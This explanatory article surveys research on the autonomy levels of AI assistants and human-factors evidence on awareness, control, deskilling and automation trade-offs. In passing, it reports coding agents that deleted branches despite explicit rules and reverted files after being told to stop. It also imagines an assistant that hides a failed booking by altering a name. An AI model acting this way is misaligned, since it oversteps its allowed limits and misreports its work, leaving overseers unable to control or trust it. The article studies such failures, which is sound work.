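# Choosing the autonomy level of AI assistants so that people stay informed and in control

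## What is an autonomy level, and what do awareness and control mean?

The autonomy level of an AI assistant is how much of the deciding and acting it does without a person's involvement. At the low end, the assistant only offers suggestions. At the high end, it completes a whole task and leaves a log. In between, the person might approve each step, or the assistant might act first and report afterwards. The choice of level matters most for agents, which are AI systems (now usually built on language models) that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser or a payment form. Engineers faced the same choice decades earlier with undersea vehicles, cockpits and control rooms. Much of the vocabulary comes from them, as does the worry that each step up in autonomy saves effort but can leave the person knowing less about what the system did and less able to change it.

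### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses this scheme to classify products. An example shows how the levels differ. An airline cancels a traveller's Thursday evening flight to Lisbon, the traveller has a meeting there at ten on Friday, and an assistant must rebook the trip.

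When the traveller is the operator, the assistant helps only when asked. The traveller decides to try the airline's website first, and the assistant summarises the fare rules or offers to fill in the passport details. It submits nothing until the traveller says so.

A collaborator shares the work with the assistant. The assistant drafts a plan, and the traveller edits it directly, keeps the phone call to the airline and hands over the search for seats. Each can see the other's progress. If the assistant starts filling in the form for the wrong date, the traveller can take over and finish it. Feng and colleagues treat handover in both directions as a control this level must have.

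As a consultant, the traveller no longer works on the form. The assistant plans and does most of the work, and asks questions that only the traveller can answer, such as whether they would rather arrive late tonight or start at six o'clock tomorrow. The traveller can pause the assistant and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly.

An approver hears from the assistant only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step. For example, the traveller might tell the assistant beforehand to ask before paying. The assistant then picks the 6:10 flight by itself and asks for a yes or no on the extra fare. Unlike a consultant, who would have said what a good flight looks like, an approver accepts or rejects the assistant's choice. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open problem at this level.

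The observer can only read a log and press an emergency off switch. If the 6:10 sells out, the assistant may buy a train ticket instead without asking. The off switch would stop further purchases but would not refund the ticket.

An assistant's autonomy level can change while its ability stays the same. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by taking one research request, for a report on generative AI's effect on the American economy, through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. A very capable agent can have a low level because its developers make it consult the user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. Developers therefore choose how much autonomy an agent has. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea to organisations, arguing that they should cap an agent's level at the accountability they are prepared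 to accept. Feng and colleagues also suggest that outside bodies issue certificates stating an agent's maximum level.

The way they propose to measure autonomy does depend on capability. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and the evaluators then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level. An agent built to run unattended would therefore be rated below the level it was designed for if it often failed. The test comes closer to measuring the highest level at which the agent is useful, and someone still has to decide whether to run it at that level.

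Autonomy also differs from reach, which is the range of things an agent can affect. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two as separate settings and points out that an agent with read-only access can run almost unsupervised at little risk, because it cannot alter any record. One example is an assistant that watches all night for available seats to Lisbon but has no means of paying for them. The same paper adapts the five levels so that the observer can "monitor and intervene", whereas the observer in the original has only an off switch. Users therefore can't reliably tell what they can do from a level's name unless its controls are also listed.

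### Ten levels and four stages

Most experiments on how automation affects the people who supervise it predate language models and use older schemes. The best-known scheme comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints the short version that most researchers cite. The table paraphrases that version and adds the cancelled flight.

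| Level | What the computer does | On the cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The traveller searches and books |
| 2 | Offers every option | Lists all the seats to Lisbon |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows three flights |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends the 6:10 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Books the 6:10 after a yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Books in ten minutes unless the traveller objects |
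| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Books and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Books; the traveller has to enquire |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Books; a message may or may not follow |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Books, whatever the traveller wants |

This list combines the computer's authority with what the person is told, though people usually read it as a single line running from human to machine. Levels 2 to 5 differ in who narrows the choice and who makes it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person hears about the computer's actions, since it acts without permission at all three. A designer could therefore move an assistant from level 9 to level 7 by adding a message, without changing its authority. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank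 wrote the list to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Sheridan did not intend it as a design guide.

The later paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level of automation at each stage.

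Two assistants for the stranded traveller could both be called intermediate, yet automate different stages. One searches airlines and ranks the results by arrival time, then leaves the traveller to choose and book. This traveller knows exactly what the booking contains but may never learn that the search left out a cheaper airline. The other assistant fills in the forms and pays once the traveller has found a flight. Here the traveller knows the alternatives well but may miss that the assistant ticked the box for travel insurance. Even if each of the four stages could only be manual or automatic, fourteen of the sixteen combinations would be intermediate, so a finding that "intermediate automation" helps or harms means little unless one knows which stage the machine took over. Perry, Segall and Kaber, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*,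 used a simulator that deliberately separated the stages, with one mode for automating each stage, plus a manual mode.

### Awareness

Awareness means knowing what the system has done, is doing and is likely to do next. Human-factors researchers call it situation awareness, and most follow the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three parts: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen. A traveller who reads "6:10, one stop" has perceived the facts. They understand them if they realise that the stop leaves forty minutes to change planes. They anticipate what will happen if they see that a small delay would make them miss the meeting, and know whether the assistant would then rebook again by itself.

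The standard way to measure awareness is to pause the task and question the person about the situation at that moment, as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does with simulations. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* says the questions should concern only what matters for the task, and each should have a clear right or wrong answer. Stopping at random moments picks up differences between designs better than asking all the questions at the end. In the traveller's case, an experimenter might pause the rebooking halfway and ask which flight the assistant is holding, or what it will do if the hold expires. A rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, asks the questions while the task keeps running, which suits settings that can't be paused, such as real traffic.

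Asking people how well informed they feel is much easier than testing what they know, but it is a much worse measure. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of fourteen earlier reviews that together cover at least 477 studies, found that self-ratings mostly do not track people's answers to factual questions. One explanation is that the ratings reflect confidence and workload instead. The review recommends SAGAT as current best practice, but notes that all the support for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who devised the technique. A critic has also warned that one of those reviews filtered results by statistical significance in a way that could exaggerate how well SAGAT scores predict performance. SAGAT is still the best available method for comparing designs, but claims that it predicts performance deserve more caution.

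### Control, and the feeling of control

Control is the ability to steer, stop or undo what a system does in time to make a difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it depends on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. This is why control needs awareness. For example, a traveller who learns of a wrong booking after the free-cancellation period has ended can still cancel, but no longer without a charge.

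Awareness alone does not give control either. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists the power to affect the outcome and the knowledge of when and how to do so as separate conditions for effective oversight. (It also lists enough self-control to act and the right intentions.) Someone reading the live log of a non-refundable purchase has the knowledge but not the power. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) notes that a person can keep the final choice over whether to use something an AI produced and still lack control over the action the AI carries out.

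Feeling in control also differs from being in control, and either can occur without the other. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 people two versions of a spreadsheet agent with the same underlying model. One acted immediately, while the other asked clarifying questions and showed an editable plan before working on the spreadsheet. Fourteen participants praised the ability to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two edited it directly, so praise for a control is weak evidence that people use it. Participants rated the planning version as easier to steer, though the finished spreadsheets differed little. Their sense of control wasn't necessarily an illusion, since they could have edited the plan even if most didn't, and they also steered the agent in other ways. They answered 88 of its 99 questions, and ten of them changed the first plan in some way,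 mostly by chat.

The more dangerous mismatch is a control that people trust but that does not work as they think. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports about three AI coding agents. In one, a developer had written rules forbidding the agent to delete branches (separate lines of work in a code repository) and had checked that the tool listed 14 such rules as active. The agent twice deleted a branch anyway. Only three of the 30 cases involved a broken control of this sort. In seventeen, the control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. No report described anyone noticing the problem before the action began, and in sixteen the person noticed only after the damage. Stopping the agent did not always help. When one user typed "STOP" during unrequested edits, the agent stopped editing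 but then ran a command to revert the files without checking for unsaved work. The incidents show that a visible setting can guarantee little, but the counts do not show how common such failures are, because Yan chose incidents with detailed records and classified them alone.

Chatbot users can show the opposite pattern. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that people's satisfaction with their chatbots exceeded their sense of control over them by 0.72 on a standardised scale, a medium to large gap, even though they could check and correct the answers. The paper suggests this is because corrections do not reliably carry over from one turn or session to the next. If so, their sense of limited control was partly accurate.

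### One axis or two?

Shneiderman puts automation on one axis and human control on another, and argues that good design can often achieve a lot of both. He rejects the trade-off that the ten levels seem to imply, in which more automation means less human control. Elevators and digital cameras, for example, automate a great deal while people still use them for their own ends. A piano has high human control and little automation, which is what its players want. An airbag has high automation and little human control, because nobody could react in time. A mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman also warns that too much automation or too much human control can be dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control can also cause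 deaths, as when a train driver is free to take a curve at any speed.

The objection is a good one against the ten levels, but it does not quite apply to the five user roles. Shneiderman's automation is the amount of work the machine does. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the absence of user involvement, so more autonomy means less involvement by definition. An assistant could search two hundred flights, check every connection and fill in every form while the traveller remains an operator. That is high automation at low autonomy, which fits the combination of high automation and high human control that Shneiderman favours.

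The elevator is also a limited example. Passengers choose the floor but have almost no control over the motor or the brakes. They can do without that control because elevator shafts are standardised and the machinery is predictable. Shneiderman places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier. Part of his case is that users of such devices think of themselves as operating them, which is evidence about how much control they feel they have. Whether people can stay in charge of the goal while an open-ended assistant takes over the means depends on how often the means matter. They often matter when booking a flight, for example, because an itinerary may leave only forty minutes for a connection.

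An experiment can settle whether a given design involves a trade-off. The experimenter would hold the task, the model and the tools fixed, vary only the autonomy level, and freeze the task at random points to ask people factual questions. The system should also fail at some point, for example by booking the wrong date, so that the experimenter can measure how long people take to notice and whether they correct the error while they still can. Endsley and Kaber ran a test of this general kind in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using a simulated control task. If people at the higher level answer as well and recover as fast as people at the lower one, the design has no trade-off worth worrying about. If they do worse, the next step is to improve the display without changing the autonomy level. If that closes the gap, the problem was the display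 rather than the autonomy level. The spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues kept the model fixed but didn't test awareness with factual questions or stage a failure, so it leaves this question open.

The setting of the experiment matters too. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, argue that models built on levels and stages may not describe how people behave in real operations, and that research should move away from artificial tasks. A volunteer in a laboratory with one flight to rebook will probably watch the assistant closely, but the traveller at the gate may watch it less because they are also on the phone to a hotel.

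## Why do people lose track of a system as it does more?

Pilots and control-room operators can be in the same position as the traveller who half-watches an assistant from the departure gate. When the system fails and they have to take over, they often do so more slowly or less well than someone who was doing the task all along. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, connect it with lapses of vigilance, too much trust in the computer, loss of awareness and decay of manual skill. In her 2000 lecture *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley also lists changed feedback and a shift from active to passive processing. These causes need different remedies. An alarm can help someone whose attention has wandered, but it does little for someone who sees every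 number and doesn't understand what the numbers mean together.

### Attention and trust

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research from 1950 on vigilance, the capacity to keep watching for something that rarely happens. When very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Somebody must then notice when the alarm itself stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

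Complacency can look the same from outside. A complacent operator could have noticed the fault but had stopped checking because the system had always worked. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one person on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly. They had relied on an automatic warning to catch that mistake instead of checking for themselves, and the warning failed.

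Complacency is hard to prevent because it is often reasonable. If an assistant gets 99 out of 100 bookings right, a traveller who checks them all gives up much of the time the assistant saves, and nearly every check finds no error. A more reliable assistant gives people even less reason to check, so they are more likely to miss the failures that remain.

### What the person no longer sees

Automation also changes the information that reaches people. In the 1980s, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a failing engine, which hid the failure from the pilot. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge described the general mechanism, in which a controller that counteracts every deviation can hide a fault until it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.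 An AI assistant could hide trouble in the same way. For example, if an airline's website rejected a passenger's name three times, the assistant might shorten the name until the form accepted it and tell the traveller only that the booking had succeeded.

In other cases the display shows one thing so well that people overlook another. In a lecture, Endsley analyses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The highly experienced crew entered "R" into the flight computer, meaning the Rozo beacon near Cali. In the computer's database, R stood for a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from its destination. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the correct course but kept descending, into mountains. The display showed their horizontal path clearly but no terrain. Endsley found no sign that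 the pilots knew how close the ground was, although they knew their altitude.

There were probably several causes at Cali. The crew were busy, they trusted the computer, their display didn't show the terrain, and they had to figure out a manoeuvre the computer had made for them. An accident report can list such causes but can't show how much each contributed.

### Watching compared with doing

The idea behind passive processing is that people learn more from making a decision than from watching someone else make it. According to Bainbridge, operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so some operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't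 have that time. Similarly, a traveller who compared ten flights knows that the 7:30 has the safer connection, while one who only approved the 6:10 may not know that the 7:30 exists.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a car-navigation task in which participants made decisions about the route. Depending on the condition, an expert system (a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation) gave no help (the manual condition), offered advice, acted once the participant agreed, acted unless the participant vetoed its choice, or decided everything alone. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long these decisions took and used factual questions to test what participants had perceived and what they had understood.

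After the failure, people who had worked under full automation decided more slowly than people who had worked manually, and slower decisions were associated with lower awareness. The loss was smaller when people had kept some control, and later simulator studies examined this effect in more detail. Participants under automation still knew the basic facts of the situation, and only their understanding of what those facts meant for the task was worse.

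This pattern led Endsley and Kiris to blame passive processing, the change from making decisions to watching a program make them. If participants had stopped looking, or if the display had kept information from them, they should have known fewer of the facts. A short laboratory session also leaves no time for skills to decay. But this is reasoning by elimination, and Endsley and Kiris called passive processing only the most likely cause. The experiment also can't show that vigilance and complacency are minor problems in real work, since volunteers in a short session have little time to become bored or build up trust. It does suggest that someone could read every line of an agent's log and still be poorly prepared to take over.

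### The rare, hard cases

Bainbridge's main argument is that years of automation tend to erode the skills operators need in an emergency. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them to monitor the automated parts and do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Their job becomes long quiet periods with occasional emergencies. In an emergency, something is usually wrong with the process and unusual actions are needed, so Bainbridge argues that the operator should be more skilled than average and less busy. Automation tends to have the opposite effect because it removes the routine work that kept the operator in practice.

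Physical skills fade without practice, especially the sense of when and how hard to act. A formerly expert operator may push a control too far and make the process swing back and forth, then be unable to tell whether the original fault or the correction is causing the swings. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators whose skills the next generation would not acquire.

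She saw another problem with monitoring. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the calculations at the computer's speed and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The solutions Lisanne Bainbridge proposed in "Ironies of Automation" include having operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate unknown faults, she thought training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

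*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies and industrial experience, not from an experiment of its own. How well its argument applies to AI assistants depends partly on whether the work can be paused. Bainbridge accepted that automatic shutdown is the simple answer where shutdown is cheap. Her hardest cases are processes that someone must stabilise at once, such as an aircraft in flight. A developer can often pause a coding agent and spend an hour reading what it did. That may restore the developer's knowledge of the code, but it won't give them the skill to find bugs if they have lost it or never had it.

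### Skill after months of assistance

The best-known measurement of skill loss after the introduction of modern AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

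Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison like this cannot show what would have happened without AI. That would require observing similar doctors who never received the tool over the same months. Assignment by date doesn't solve this, because it determined which examinations used AI, not which doctors were exposed to it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres examined almost twice as many patients in the second period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes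 in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The detection rate also fell more at the centres that had started with higher rates, which could partly be regression to the mean (the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones).

In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before the tool arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. This makes the result harder to interpret. The doctors may have become less skilled, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. Or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rates both with and without the AI.

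Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Once the analysis took account of which doctor had performed each examination, the less experienced group's rates before AI and after its removal were about equal.

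The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, it may come more from habits of attention than from lost ability. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also precise enough to count against a lasting drop as large as the Polish one, at least for polyps of that size. However, the Norwegian study didn't count smaller growths, it had no comparison group that never used AI, and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

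### Learning with an assistant

People who are new to a task risk never learning the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with a randomised trial, which avoids the main weakness of the Polish study. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several waiting tasks at once. Everyone used Trio to build two small features, and half the programmers had a chat assistant that could write the code. All then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The assisted group finished the features about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

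Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding or the debugging averaged under 40%, while those who asked for explanations or concepts averaged 65% or more. These subgroups were small, though, and participants chose how to work, so the better scorers may have been more eager to learn. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it shows that people learned less in one sitting but doesn't show whether programmers lose skills over months.

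Earlier evidence was more reassuring. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who trained with a code generator afterwards did as well without it as beginners who had never had it, and a week later they did slightly, though not significantly, better. They also had to modify code by hand during training, which may have protected their learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the experiments overall have repeatedly found later unassisted ability to be unchanged or reduced, depending heavily on how people interact with the AI. It does not claim that current evidence proves a loss of learning at scale.

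The evidence over longer periods is mainly correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to two elite international contests, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but there was no such association among users on the contests' rosters. AI may have slowed the first group down, but people who were already improving slowly may also have turned to AI more.

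### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": supervising agents wears away the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision needs. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's plans, tool calls and results, which arrive faster than anyone can review them. So they take shortcuts and scrutinise permission prompts less. Because they do less of the work themselves, they gradually lose the expertise to judge it, or never develop it. Developers may make this worse by training new systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage even less scrutiny.

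The early steps have the most direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which people accepted wrong suggestions from AI systems, and others in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. They also cite research on experienced developers, who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is evidence that oversight is often poor, but not that the same people used to be better at it.

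Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the decline itself comes from research on older automation, developers' accounts of their own fading attention, and studies of related activities. One of these studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is far from showing that they would miss an agent's mistakes months later. The endoscopy studies are more relevant, but those doctors held the instrument themselves and used AI as an extra check on what they saw. The training loop is a conjecture, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential". It would also occur only if developers rewarded approvals without separately checking whether the approved work was right.

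Researchers could test the thesis directly by planting the same kinds of error in an agent's work at the start and again after six months, then comparing how well the errors are caught by its overseers and by colleagues who had kept doing the task by hand. Until someone does this, the thesis is plausible but unproven. It is more plausible for loss of expertise than for loss of attention, since a tired reviewer can recover overnight.

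Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while a plan is still unfolding. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Some proposed remedies are for developers, and others are for the organisations that use agents. Developers could ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, reserve approvals for decisions that need human judgement, and group related changes for review. Organisations could schedule breaks, move people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. Some of these remedies have experimental support. For example, making people think before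 they see an AI's answer can reduce overreliance, though they may like such systems less. Others are untested, such as tracking whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its overseer tires.

Other research raises doubts about two of the proposals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer is still paying attention, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling people afterwards which errors were planted might avoid this. The other proposal is to alternate between assisted and unassisted work. The Polish doctors were already doing that. After the AI was introduced, they performed nearly half of the examinations in the study without it. If AI caused their drop in detection, regular unassisted work was not enough to prevent it.

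## Do intermediate levels keep operators informed? Evidence from simulators and control rooms

A designer could leave people a permanent share of the task instead of having them alternate between assisted and unassisted work. The car-navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris made such an intermediate level look promising, but later experiments suggest that it matters a great deal which part of the task people keep.

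### Thirty students and ten levels

Endsley and Kaber compared ten ways of dividing a single task. Their 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, and an earlier one by Kaber and Endsley evidently describe the same experiment. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They received a reward for eliminating a box and a penalty if it reached the centre. No one could eliminate all the boxes, so the students needed a strategy for choosing among them.

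The scheme splits this work into four functions: monitoring the display, generating possible strategies, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigns every function to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
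| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
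| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The student's share of the work does not shrink steadily with each level. At level 6 the student and the computer select an option together, while at level 7 the student selects alone but does not help generate the options.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered factual questions about the state of the task.

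While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped carry out strategies that the students had devised and chosen themselves. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies. The 1999 paper reports that performance was worse when the student and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suspected overload, which is plausible if the students were considering the computer's ideas as well as their own. But joint generation looks better when measured by missed boxes. Students missed the most under manual control and the fewest at levels 7 and 8, and level 8 involves joint generation.

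After a failure, students recovered better if they had been helping to implement the strategy, for example by picking out boxes one at a time. They took longer to regain control, and then dealt with fewer boxes, if they had been working at level 3 or level 8, where they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think this drew their attention to future boxes and away from what was happening at that moment.

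Awareness differed between levels only on questions about what the situation meant, such as which boxes had priority. Students did best on these questions at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they did not have to select a strategy alone. They also reported less workload when the computer selected the strategy, although performance improved only slightly.

No intermediate level was best at everything. Level 3 was among the best while the automation worked but among the worst after it failed. Students at level 8 understood the situation well but recovered slowly, so awareness alone did not prepare them to take over. Students also understood the situation better under full automation than under manual control, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris had found. The most likely reason is that the boxes kept students so busy that any relief gave them time to look at the screen. Later experiments suggest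 that this advantage disappears when people have a second task to spend that time on.

When the system failed in this experiment, control also passed to the student. The recovery results therefore show how well people take over once they know they must, but not whether they notice a bad choice by a system that is still running.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments provides a larger body of evidence. Three of its authors later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues. The reply summarises the pattern that more automation helps while the system works and does more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

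For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation. A condition ranked higher if the machine had more authority within a stage of the work or had taken over a later stage. The analysts then ranked the same conditions by their results and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
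|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit for routine performance is the clearest of these results. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, one of which was the experiment with the boxes. The workload results were just as mixed. The method also ignores the size of the differences. It treats conditions as tied unless they differ significantly, so small experiments will often score zero, and a correlation of −0.34 does not show how many seconds operators lose or how many errors they make when the automation fails.

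The most influential finding comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also recommended or chose an action. Here the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a takeover fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation, which is close to passive processing, is that people remember what they generate themselves better than what they are given.

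This would explain a sharp increase in automation's drawbacks at that boundary, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysts looked for the boundary only after seeing the overall results. From the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a takeover, so the −0.90 is based on those two. The boundary also fits poorly with the experiment on boxes, in which automating the selection was associated with better understanding, and automating the implementation was what mainly harmed recovery.

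The meta-analysis is evidence against the simple rule that medium levels are best. It found no level up to which automation was free of drawbacks. Each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance but also raise the risk after a failure.

### How large is the trade-off?

More automation can improve average results but make failures harder to handle, because the machine takes over work the person used to do. It reacts to routine events faster and more consistently than a person does. But the person makes fewer decisions and may turn to other work, so if the machine fails, they have more work to take back and know less about the current situation.

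Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, which studies automation for future nuclear plants, measured both effects in the same people in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015). Sixteen employees each ran a simulated chemical plant for about ten hours. They had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within range, and could start the main trials only after running the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. An earlier experiment with 101 students had suffered from their lack of training.

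At the intermediate level, the software warned that a value was about to leave its range, proposed a correction and showed how much time was left. The operator could confirm the proposal, dismiss it or make a different adjustment by hand. This is close to an AI assistant that asks before acting. The table gives the average number of seconds per minute that at least one value was out of range.

| Level | Minute before a change in a customer's order | Minute after production resumed | Minute after a fault |
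|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

People handled faults almost as well with the intermediate level as they did by hand, and the plant ran much more steadily in quiet periods. The intermediate level helped far less after a customer's order changed. A fourth version let operators choose which parts of the plant to automate. It performed nearly as well as full automation in normal running, but its time after a fault was worse than the intermediate level's, at 11.9 seconds compared with 7.0.

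The value of the intermediate level depends on how often faults occur and how much they matter. Compared with full automation, it added 1.6 seconds out of range in an ordinary minute and saved 9.7 seconds in the minute after a fault. If every second counted equally, the intermediate level would be better only when faults affected more than about one minute in seven. If they affected one minute in a thousand, a second out of range after a fault would have to be about 165 times as bad as an ordinary one. That may be true of a reactor or an aircraft but is unlikely for most spreadsheets.

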